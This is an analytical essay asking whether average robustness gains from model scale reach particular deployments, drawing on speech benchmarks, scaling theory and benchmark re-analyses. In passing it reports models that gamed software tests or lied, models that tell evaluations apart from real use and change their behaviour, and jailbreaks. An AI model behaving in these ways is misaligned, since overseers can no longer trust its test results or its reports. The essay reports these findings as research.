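# Average robustness gains from scale and the safety of particular AI deployments

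## The claim that robustness grows with scale, and the doubt about particular deployments

Robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps performing when its inputs differ from its training data, or when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Larger models trained on more data tend, on average, to handle unfamiliar inputs better, and some people conclude that AI's safety problems will shrink as models grow. Others answer that harm happens to particular people in particular deployments, and that average robustness can rise without improving in every deployment.

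In speech recognition, for example, *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested three sizes of Meta's Omnilingual ASR model on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. The smallest had 300 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 7 billion. The paper measured word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts, as a percentage of the words actually spoken.

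| Speech tested | 300 million | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 languages, unscripted | 39.2 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Zulu, unscripted | 34.6 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Igbo, unscripted | 44.6 | 39.5 | 45.9 |
| Hausa, unscripted | 40.1 | 36.6 | 50.2 |
| Hausa, mostly read aloud | 40.3 | 30.2 | 25.0 |

The average error falls as the models get larger, and 12 of the 14 languages do better with the largest model than with the smallest. (The printed average for the smallest model looks slightly too low, since its 14 language scores average 40.6, which would make the gain larger.) But a Hausa call centre that upgraded because of that average would have a system that gets half the words wrong.

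The jump in the Hausa figure is hard to interpret, and the paper gives no reason for it. The same models improved steadily with size on Hausa read aloud, so the largest has plainly learned more Hausa than the smallest. With about 2,000 Hausa sentences in the benchmark, chance is an unlikely cause, though a fault in one run could produce the same number. All three researchers work for Intron Health, which develops a competing system that had the lowest average error in the comparison.

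### Shift, attack and scale

A *domain* is a particular setting of use, such as a site, region, language, user group, task or kind of situation. Hausa conversation and one hospital's emergency department are both domains. A *pooled result* is a single score averaged over all test cases, whatever their domain. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group for which a model does worst.

*Distribution shift* means that the data a model is used on come from a different source than the data it was trained on. For example, two wildlife cameras may photograph the same species from different angles, in different light, and against different backgrounds. Researchers therefore measure both *in-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on new data like the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on data from a different source.

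*Adversarial robustness* concerns inputs that an opponent has designed. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) searched for short strings of text that, when appended to spam emails, would make a classifier accept them as legitimate. They defined robustness as the share of attacked examples that the model still classifies correctly. Conversely, the *attack success rate* is the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed. Because attackers search for a model's weak points, good results on distribution shifts, such as a new camera site, give no assurance about attacks.

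*Scale* covers model size, training data and training compute. *Capability* is general performance on broad benchmarks, which usually rises with scale, though the two diverge more often than people in the debate acknowledge. A newer model is generally more capable than its predecessor, but it may also have had different safety training, and that training may do more than its size to explain its better behaviour.

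### Accuracy on the line

Much of the optimism about distribution shift goes back to one finding about image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of models on one dataset, from logistic regression to modern neural networks, and tested each on two sets of images, one from the training source and one from elsewhere. They plotted each model as a dot, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical. Both axes use the probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. This spreads out scores crowded near 100 percent. Across the project, they trained more than 3,000 models.

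When each model's accuracy on the original images was plotted against its accuracy on the new ones, the points fell on a nearly straight line. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and its later imitation CIFAR-10.2, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation among 1,060 models. Models lost accuracy on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

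One test by Miller and colleagues bears directly on particular deployments. Using satellite images, they scored each model on later years and only in the region where it did worst. The linear trend held there too, accounting for 98.4 percent of the variation among 162 models, so models that were more accurate overall also tended to be more accurate in their worst region.

They also worked out a toy case that shows why such a line might appear. Take two classes of data, each a round cloud of points in many dimensions, with centres at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. At the new site the centres shrink or stretch by a factor $\alpha$, the spread changes by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also move a distance $\beta$ in some random direction $\Delta$. For a classifier that judges points by how far they lie along a direction $\theta$ (of length one), the two accuracies are related by

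$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. The first term is a straight line, the same for every model. The second is the scatter around it. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero and the scatter vanishes.

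That result depends on the shift being unrelated to the model. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to make the second term large, which is one reason adversarial robustness does not follow the line. A site could have the same effect by accident if its data differed along a feature that some models rely on and others ignore.

Something similar may have happened with hospital images. Camelyon17 is a set of images of breast cancer tissue in which the test slides come from a hospital that contributed no training data and has its own staining and imaging practices. Models with about 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50 percent, which is chance level in this task, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

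Miller and colleagues reported other exceptions. When they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line accounted for only 44 percent of the variation, against 93 percent for noise with the same statistical structure as the images. One split of the wildlife photographs also gave an irregular trend, and on another, models pretrained on a broader image collection followed a different line from the rest. They concluded that not all shifts have linear trends, and they left open which ones do. Other researchers have since found subsets of test data on which the trend reverses.

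### The reassuring argument

People seldom write the optimistic case out as a deduction, but it needs these steps:

1. Pooled robustness rises with scale.
2. Each deployment shares in the rise.
3. What failure remains is tolerable.
4. So safety problems shrink as models grow.

The first premise has the most evidence, at least for distribution shift. The evidence is less clear for attacks, and Howe and colleagues warned against simply assuming that adversarial robustness improves with size. They thought that studying the trends could still show which robustness problems would need new methods and which ones scale would solve "by default".

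The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the best case for that premise is that good behaviour comes from one general competence. Suppose a model handles a Zulu caller, a legal question and an attempt to trick it in the same way, by understanding what the person wants and what would do harm, and acting accordingly. Then nobody needs to prepare it for each domain separately, and a more capable model, which understands more, will behave better even in domains that no tester thought of. On this view, the straight line is no coincidence, and the exceptions will disappear as models' understanding improves.

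*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay that invites criticism, comes close to holding this view. It argues that language models learn what is good and bad from the text they first train on, and that later training easily pushes them into a "good attractor", a pattern of good behaviour they tend to return to. It says jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its safety rules) work by confusing models about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and it expects more capable models to be less easily confused. The author is "fairly convinced" of this, but concedes that scaling experiments on jailbreaks came out as "basically a wash".

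The idea has gained supporters as models have improved. In 2020 John Wentworth, in *Alignment By Default*, asked whether simply adding data and compute would produce AI that shares human values, and put the chance at about 10 percent. In January 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that newer models from several developers behave better than those of mid-2025. He measures this with an automated audit in which one model tries to get the tested model to misbehave in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown, and another model judges the transcript. He calls this metric very imperfect but the best available.

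Leike's account supports the first premise less than it seems to. He credits the gains to specific additions to training, such as example data and prompts aimed at one kind of misbehaviour. He also recalls that several of the early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for its results) behaved worse, including one that gamed its software tests and another that lied a great deal. Capability and good behaviour both rose over 2025, but by his account the improvement in behaviour took deliberate work.

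### The opposing view

Critics can grant the first premise. Their quarrel is with the second and third.

Their objection to the second is that the improvement never reaches some domains. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) tested 37 systems on an hour of studio-quality audio of one speaker reading from Mali's constitution in Bambara. OpenAI's Whisper models, which had no Bambara in their training, had word error rates above 100 percent at all five sizes and versions tested, because they invented words nobody had spoken. The smallest scored 113 percent and the newest large one 121. Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, which had seen some Bambara, had an error rate of 63 percent, while a 114-million-parameter model built for the language had one of 48. Diallo and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough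 for underrepresented languages.

A defender could fairly reply that training data is part of scale, and that a big enough collection would eventually include plenty of Bambara. That may be true, but the second premise is then a claim about what developers choose to collect rather than about growth, and a Bambara speaker cannot count on them to make that choice.

An update that improves a model on average can also make it worse for a particular group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital that adds laboratory results to its risk model. The model flags the 20 percent of emergency visits most likely to end in admission. After the update, it caught more of the patients who were later admitted, but among those with no laboratory results yet it caught 4.2 percent, compared with 18.8 percent when the researchers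 only retrained the old model. The flagged share is fixed, so when patients with results move up the ranking, others drop out. Data from a second hospital gave nearly the same figures.

This update added a new kind of input, so it is related to scaling but is not an example of it. Still, separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside, and a hospital that looked only at the pooled result would have had no reason to set them.

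The third premise, that the remaining failures are tolerable, depends on how bad they are and where they happen. It therefore depends on *exposure*, which is how often people use a system in a domain and how much power it has to do harm there. A thousand mistakes in film recommendations do less harm than one missed emergency. In radiology, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) reports that language models became more robust when they could look up reference material before answering. But robustness fell on 9 of 104 questions in one set and 3 of 65 in another, in some cases steeply, as the models' answers shifted together. A clinic that uses one model to check another gets little protection if both fail on the same question.

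*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, states the doubt most broadly. According to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, the report found rapid progress in mathematics and coding but persistent weakness in languages other than English, and an "evaluation gap" between test scores and performance in real use. However, its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, notes that some failures, such as made-up facts, have become less common.

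Doubt about particular deployments is often confused with a worry about future models. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike says that today's work happens "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Both are asking whether good behaviour will last as models outgrow human checking. Someone could be unworried about that and still doubt that current models serve a particular clinic or language community well.

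### What would count as evidence

To tell which side is right, researchers need to measure robustness in one domain across several models that differ mainly in scale. A rising average doesn't help, because both sides expect one. A low score from one model in one domain doesn't help either, because the reassuring argument is consistent with some domains starting low, provided they improve with scale.

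The second premise would gain support if such curves rose in domains that researchers had picked beforehand, including ones unlike the training data and the one where models do worst. The satellite result is evidence of this kind. The premise would lose support if the curve stayed flat or fell in some domain, and did so again on fresh test data. It would also lose support if models that had been equally accurate elsewhere got widely different results at a new site, as they did on the Camelyon17 hospital. Hausa conversation may be a domain where the curve doesn't rise, but that result needs to be repeated. Evidence for the third premise has to include the severity of errors and people's exposure to them, because an error count gives a garbled greeting the same weight as a garbled drug dose.

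These measurements are harder to make than a pooled score. The African speech benchmark contains only 46 sentences of Fulani, too few to detect anything but a large change. Comparing successive versions of a model does not separate the effect of scale from the developer's other changes. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests models on varied versions of maths problems, a newer model was more robust than its predecessor, but larger models were more robust in one model family and not in another. Results also vary from run to run. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which compared updates to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, found that average gains were the net result of some questions improving and others getting worse. It also found that asking each question only once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and it recommends at least three samples per question.

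According to the AAP release, some models can now tell an evaluation from a real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Even a well-designed test in the right domain may therefore not predict how those models behave in use, so some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring them in deployment.

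## What an average gain implies for a part: the arithmetic and the theory

The reassuring argument assumes that each deployment shares in the average improvement. The average doesn't guarantee this, and a few lines of arithmetic show how far a single deployment can fall short of it.

Suppose a test covers several domains. Let $w_d$ be the share of test cases that come from domain $d$, and $e_d$ the rate at which the system fails there. The pooled failure rate is

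$$e = \sum_d w_d\, e_d$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total, which means $w_d e_d \le e$. A failure rate can't exceed 1 either. So

$$e_d \le \min\left(1, \frac{e}{w_d}\right)$$

A domain's failure rate reaches the limit $e/w_d$ when the domain contains every failure. The pooled failure rate constrains the domain only when it is below the domain's share of cases. If a domain has 1 percent of the cases, a pooled rate of 4 percent or 1 percent puts no limit on its failure rate. A pooled rate of 0.1 percent limits it to 10 percent.

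Now suppose the test has 10,000 cases, and the old model fails on 400 of them and the new one on 100. The small domain has 100 cases, and both models fail on 50 of them. The pooled failure rate has fallen from 4 percent to 1 percent, while the domain's share of all failures has risen from 12.5 percent to 50 percent. Failures in the other 9,900 cases fell sevenfold, from 350 to 50, so most users benefit from the new model. But a clinic or call centre that works only in this domain would see either model fail half the time.

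Nobody in this example is worse off, and the upgrade is still a good idea. But the pooled result doesn't show that the small domain got safer. The domain could even have got worse, because the pooled rate would still be 1 percent if the new model failed on all 100 of the domain's cases and made no mistakes anywhere else.

That is the worst case. Whether gains are concentrated in some domains and absent from others depends on how models learn, and researchers have theories that support either outcome.

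### Use and severity

Even a domain's own failure rate doesn't settle how much harm happens there. Expected harm is

$$H = \sum_d n_d\, e_d\, s_d$$

where $n_d$ is the number of uses in the domain and $s_d$ is the average harm from one failure. Exposure enters through both.

Suppose a system fails once in 10 uses and people use it 1,000 times, which gives 100 failures. Its successor fails once in 100 uses, but people use it 20,000 times, which gives 200 failures. The number of failures doubles even though the failure rate is ten times lower.

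A defender can reasonably ask what people did before in the 19,000 new cases. If they used another method that failed 5 percent of the time, it caused 950 failures and the new system causes 190, so total harm has fallen a lot. It is therefore wrong to compare only the number of AI failures. The calculation must also include what the AI replaced, which can differ between domains.

Even when use stays the same, expected harm can rise while the average failure rate falls, because some failures are more severe than others. A phone service might take 99,000 routine calls and 1,000 emergencies, where a failed emergency call does 500 times as much harm as a failed routine one. The old system fails on 4 percent of routine calls and 2 percent of emergencies. The new one fails on 1 percent of routine calls and 3 percent of emergencies. The pooled failure rate drops from about 4 percent to about 1 percent,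 but expected harm rises by about 15 percent. Failures can also become more severe because people give more capable systems riskier work.

### Skills in order of use

One theory of how models learn makes it quite likely that a rare domain gets left out. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word, and average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. Particular abilities, though, sometimes appear suddenly at a certain size. To explain both facts at once, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed three hypotheses:

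1. Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and facts, which they call *quanta*. A model either has one or it doesn't.
2. Some skills reduce loss more than others, because more of the text calls for them. Well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, and a larger network gets further down the same list.
3. How often text calls for a skill follows a power law. The skill at rank $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

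In the simplest version, each prediction needs one skill. Loss is $a$ when the model has the skill and $b$ when it doesn't. A model with the first $n$ skills then has average loss

$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The loss can never go below $a$, and the excess above $a$ shrinks smoothly as $n^{-\alpha}$, even though each skill arrives all at once. The smoothness comes from averaging over thousands of small jumps.

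Suppose skill frequency falls as rank to the power −2, so that $\alpha = 1$. A model that goes from 100 skills to 1,000 cuts its average excess loss about tenfold, because the share of predictions that need a missing skill drops from about 0.6 percent to 0.06 percent. A domain that needs skill 5,000 gains nothing. That skill is needed about once in 41 million predictions on training text, but users in that domain may need it in every request.

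Enough scale would make the domain work. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network five times larger would reach skill 5,000. If a model instead needs some fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the data required grows with the square of the skill's rank. Going from 100 skills to 1,000 would take 100 times as much data, and going from 1,000 to 5,000 would multiply that by another 25. The domain would then suddenly start working. Its performance curve is flat until that point, so it can't be used to estimate how far away the jump is.

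The evidence that this describes real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. They then measured the loss of Pythia, a family of openly released language models of different sizes, on about 10 million pieces of text. On some words the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most words need several skills at once. They also say that their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. If so, performance in a rare domain may improve a little with each larger model rather than jump at a particular size.

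The example above also exaggerates the numbers for language. For Pythia, $\alpha$ was estimated at about 0.083, so frequency falls as rank to the power −1.08. (A separate estimate, from grouping similar predictions, gave −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.) With $\alpha$ at 0.083, learning ten times as many skills cuts excess loss by only about 17 percent, so a tenfold average gain made this way would require learning vastly more skills. Rare skills are also less rare than in the example, so going from skill 1,000 to skill 5,000 would take about 6 times more data instead of 25.

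### Learning hidden under the average

Later work supports the idea that sudden learning hides under smooth averages, but it complicates the idea that frequency alone sets the order.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked loss on individual examples during training and split each change in loss into parts, according to the directions in which the network's parameters had moved. One of their models learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they found groups that matched the positions of the digits. When they grouped them by the split-up curves, they also found the model learning to carry a digit, which wasn't visible in the ordinary curves. They found interpretable groups in English text too. The addition result suggests that reporting one score per domain may not solve the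 problem, because three-digit addition already looks like a narrow domain and its examples still contained a hidden skill.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, work out how long a network should take to learn a skill. Their answer is that the time is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need skill $q$ and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard the skill is to learn given the set $I$ of skills the network already has. A rare skill can come early if it is a small step from something the network knows, and a common one can come late if it isn't. With 64 artificial tasks of matched difficulty, the more frequent tasks did come first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time), and the average loss took 22.6 times as long to make its drop as a typical single task did.

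Minniti and colleagues' most useful result for this question comes from a small network that learned to write numbers as English words from only 300 examples. It got 84.9 percent of a balanced test set right, but only 61.7 percent of numbers with a gap of zeros inside them, such as 3002. The researchers then wrote a program for the task, built a model from the program's structure, and trained an ordinary network to match both that model's internal steps and the right answers. Overall accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and accuracy on the numbers with zero gaps by 27, so the weak part improved most once someone had worked out what it needed. The researchers have not tested their theory on natural language or on large language models.

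*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that networks learn rare domains sooner than their rarity would suggest. The experimenters trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one of them ten times rarer than the other. They expected the rare task to take about ten times as long to learn, but it took about twice as long. The common task dominates the updates to the network's parameters until the network has learned it, and then the network learns the rare one. In the paper's simplified model, the delay grows in proportion to rarity with the most basic training algorithm, stays fixed however rare the task is with another, and falls in between with Adam, a common choice in practice.

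### The case for transfer

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so learning one does not help with another. If skills combine, a model could do well in a domain it has barely seen, as long as it has learned the component skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that this should happen.

Arora and Goyal picture a huge collection of short texts, each of which takes $k$ randomly chosen skills to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a text, and Arora and Goyal assume that its errors on these questions track its excess loss. Because skills are mixed at random, weakness in a large share of them would show up in many texts. If the model goes wrong on only a small fraction $\theta$ of texts, its weakness on particular skills must therefore be limited. For example, if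 each text takes 16 skills and the model goes wrong on 10 percent of texts, their theorem implies that for at least 80 percent of skills, the model goes wrong on no more than a quarter of the texts that need them.

The result also applies to combinations of skills. Under the scaling law used in the paper, making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its excess loss. The larger model should then be at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills, and another tenfold increase should bring groups of four to that level. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion possible groups of four, far more than any training set could cover, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect gains in domains that nobody prepared for.

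However, the guarantee covers only most skills and puts no limit on the rest, which is where a rare domain would be. When some skills are more common than others, "most" is measured by frequency of use, so all the rarest skills could be left out. The guarantee also doesn't apply under distribution shift, when the kind of text changes. And real text comes in clusters, such as news, science and code. Arora and Goyal say that overall gains must drive gains within clusters, but that their theory "cannot predict the rate" in any one of them, which someone running a particular deployment needs to know.

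An experiment on small language models suggests that learning simple skills helps a model combine them but isn't enough. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning a verb into its -ing form and then capitalising it. They tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 points over the first trillion words and word fragments of training, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

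Models usually learned composite tasks no earlier than their parts, in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases a model learned a composite task before one of its parts, and in 3 before both, so models do not always use the parts that the researchers designed. Composite tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout, though much larger models may well manage them. The order of learning was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. So if a domain depends on a skill that one model learns late, a competitor's model may well learn it late too. However, the correlations dropped substantially when the accuracy mark depended on each model's own best score instead of being the same for every model.

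Transfer is more plausible where many domains depend on the same factor. Refusing harmful requests may be an example, since there is evidence that one shared factor drives refusals.

### Whose standard counts

All of the calculations so far assume that people agree on what a failure is. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, think this assumption breaks down as AI systems reach more people. They separate the quality that a group of people would actually recognise in a system from the metric that researchers compute as a stand-in for it. Their argument goes like this:

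1. A metric reflects the people whose data went into the test.
2. As datasets grow, they take in more communities.
3. Communities can have conflicting standards, so that no single metric suits all of them.
4. So the risk that the metric misrepresents some community grows with the dataset.

They cite, among other work, a survey on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, which covered people in 233 countries and territories and found large differences between cultures. They also cite research on India, where algorithmic unfairness follows lines of caste and religion that measures designed in the West tend to miss.

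The claims about metrics and conflicting standards seem right, but the claim about growth has problems. A larger dataset mostly reveals communities that already existed and whose standards the metric already ignored. A growing user base does create new harm, because more people then rely on a system that nobody judged by their standards. A conflict between standards also doesn't mean that quality falls, since scaling leaves a community no better off only if its standard is unrelated or opposed to the metric. Many failures are failures by anyone's standard, such as a speech recogniser making up words for users in Mali, and scale did reduce errors in most of the African languages tested. The argument is stronger on matters such as how to discuss religion, where a model's score could rise while a community likes its answers less.

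Diaz and Madaio argue from existing literature, and one of their main analogies, the "curse of multilinguality", is weaker than it looks. The curse is that a model gets worse in every language as its training data covers more languages. That happens because languages compete for a limited number of parameters, but developers who scale up usually add parameters too. A direct test would ask members of several communities to rate the answers of successively larger models, each by their own standard, and see whether the ratings rise together.

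One part of their argument still holds, and it weakens the bound at the start of this section, which covers only failures as the metric defines them. If a community makes up 10 percent of the cases and the pooled failure rate is 0.1 percent, the system fails this community at most 1 percent of the time by that definition, but the rate could be anything if failures are counted as the community counts them.

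### When the average is enough

None of this matters much in the situations that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He argues that average performance is then good enough. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases lets it adapt before the mistakes add up to much.

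He makes this precise with three quantities. The most that any single decision can cost is $\rho$. The delay $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of what happened. The total number of decisions is $T$. The goal is for the system to end up within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what a fully aligned system would have achieved. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time.

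But this guarantee still limits only the total shortfall, and much of that shortfall can fall in one small domain. Suppose the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1 and $k$ is 10. Over a million decisions, the allowed shortfall is $10{,}000\rho$. A domain with 1 percent of the decisions has 10,000 of them, so the system could get every one of them as wrong as possible and still meet the goal. After 100 million decisions, the allowed shortfall is $100{,}000\rho$ and the domain has a million decisions, so the loss there can average at most a tenth of the maximum. The guarantee does eventually limit the average loss in a small domain, but this takes many more decisions than limiting the average loss overall.

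Christiano's argument also requires that someone can tell good decisions from bad ones. He assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value, which he says nobody can compute in practice. The mathematical result holds for a simpler learning problem than training a neural network, and for neural networks he offers plausible reasons instead of a proof. If nobody notices a deployment's failures, or nobody reports them to the developer, retraining has no examples of them to learn from.

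He proposes the low-stakes case as a cleaner problem to solve first, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes, and leaves catastrophes for separate treatment. He also warns that a society could still get into serious trouble through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. One reviewer of the essay later argued that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem.

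If the reviewer is right, that would be reassuring about draft emails, where a bad result does little harm and people can see and correct it, but not about triage in an emergency department. In triage, $\rho$ is a patient's life, and retraining the model every month corrects the error only for later patients.

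## Benchmark results re-analysed by subset and by individual

In principle, some cases can get worse while the average improves. To see whether this happens in practice, several research groups have re-analysed standard benchmarks by subset or by individual test case.

### A search for reversals

Miller and colleagues had already met exceptions to accuracy on the line. In 2023 Damien Teney and colleagues reported that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are sometimes inversely related on real datasets, which shows up when the comparison covers a more varied set of models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, went further and looked for reversals inside the benchmarks that do follow the line. Their method, OODSelect, has five steps:

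1. Train many models on data from some sources, varying the architecture, starting weights and training settings. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy on fresh data from the same sources.
3. Run every model on every example from a new source, and record a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
4. Pick a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
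5. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

There are astronomically many ways to choose 1,000 images from 6,000, so the search can't try them all. Instead it gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

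The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on the old sources and weighted accuracy on the new source, both after the probit transform. The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size. The search used 60 percent of the models, another 20 percent were used to choose the search settings, and the final correlations come from the remaining 20 percent.

In the chest X-ray test, models trained on four hospital collections to detect any abnormality were tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between performance on the original collections and performance on the full fifth collection was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on the subset. For wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from a new location and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. In PACS, where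 models train on photos, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, the correlation reversed only on small subsets.

The table shows the largest subset in each test with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which is the threshold the researchers use for a reversal. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models can't distort it. (For the 55,000 X-rays, the researchers' chart gives −0.60 but their full table of results gives −0.46, which appears here.)

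| Test set | Correlation, full set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
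| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

A model can do better than another on a whole test set while doing worse on 77 percent of it. Suppose model A gets 75 percent of that subset right and 55 percent of the rest, while model B gets 72 percent and 98 percent. Model B's pooled accuracy is 78 percent, against 70 percent for model A, and all of its advantage comes from the smaller part.

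### What the controls rule out

The obvious objection is that anyone who searches a large dataset for bad subsets will find some.

The check on held-out models answers the simplest version of this objection, that the search picked out flukes. On any one image, the more accurate models may be right more often than the others, or less often. Leaving aside the probit transform, the trend on a subset is the average of these tendencies over its images, so the search amounts to collecting the images with the most negative tendencies. If those tendencies were flukes, they would vanish on new models. On chest X-rays they persisted, and the correlation among held-out models was −0.97 or lower for subsets of 5,000 to 30,000 images.

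Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so the reversals don't come from subsampling. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, because almost every model fails on them and their scores barely differ. At hospital 5, however, the correlation was −0.44 on the 5,000 hardest slides and −0.43 on the 5,000 that the search picked, so ordinary difficulty could explain the result at that size.

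Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some architecture families and checked the result on others. The reversal was weaker but still present, which suggests that models in the same family share some of their flaws.

Four parts of the objection remain. The first is that some reversals depend on a few extreme models. The researchers write that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true for X-rays and online comments. But at hospital 5 and on the sketches, the rank correlation on the largest "reversed" subset is positive. For 1,000 wildlife images, the correlation shrinks from −0.77 to −0.22 when calculated by rank, although some larger subsets of the wildlife images show a clear reversal on both measures.

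As the X-ray subset grows from 30,000 to 60,000 images, the correlation rises from −0.99 to about zero, almost certainly because the search has run out of images that better models get wrong and is adding ones they get right. The 55,000 images are therefore a mixture of both kinds, and their average hides the differences between them. The senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, overstates the result in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* when she says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range gives the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and a correlation as weak as −0.3 doesn't make the best model the worst. Correlations also show how reliably models with better averages do worse on a subset, but not how much worse, so a near-perfect reversal could amount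 to a loss of half a percentage point.

Third, the check tested new models on the same images that the search had picked, so it doesn't establish that anyone could tell beforehand which of next month's patients will be affected.

The fourth gap is the lack of a clear description of those patients, which a hospital would need to act on the finding. The researchers report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. But one pleural label was only modestly more common in the selected images (68 percent) than in the full set (61 percent). The wildlife subset is easier to characterise because it includes half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded pictures show centred animals in daylight. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart,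 but the answers were inconsistent.

The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that a strong positive trend on a whole test set is compatible with a large, stable set of cases where the trend is reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues put this at about the right strength in their conference proceedings abstract, where they write that the positive trend "can be" an artifact of pooling. The preprint has "is often" instead.

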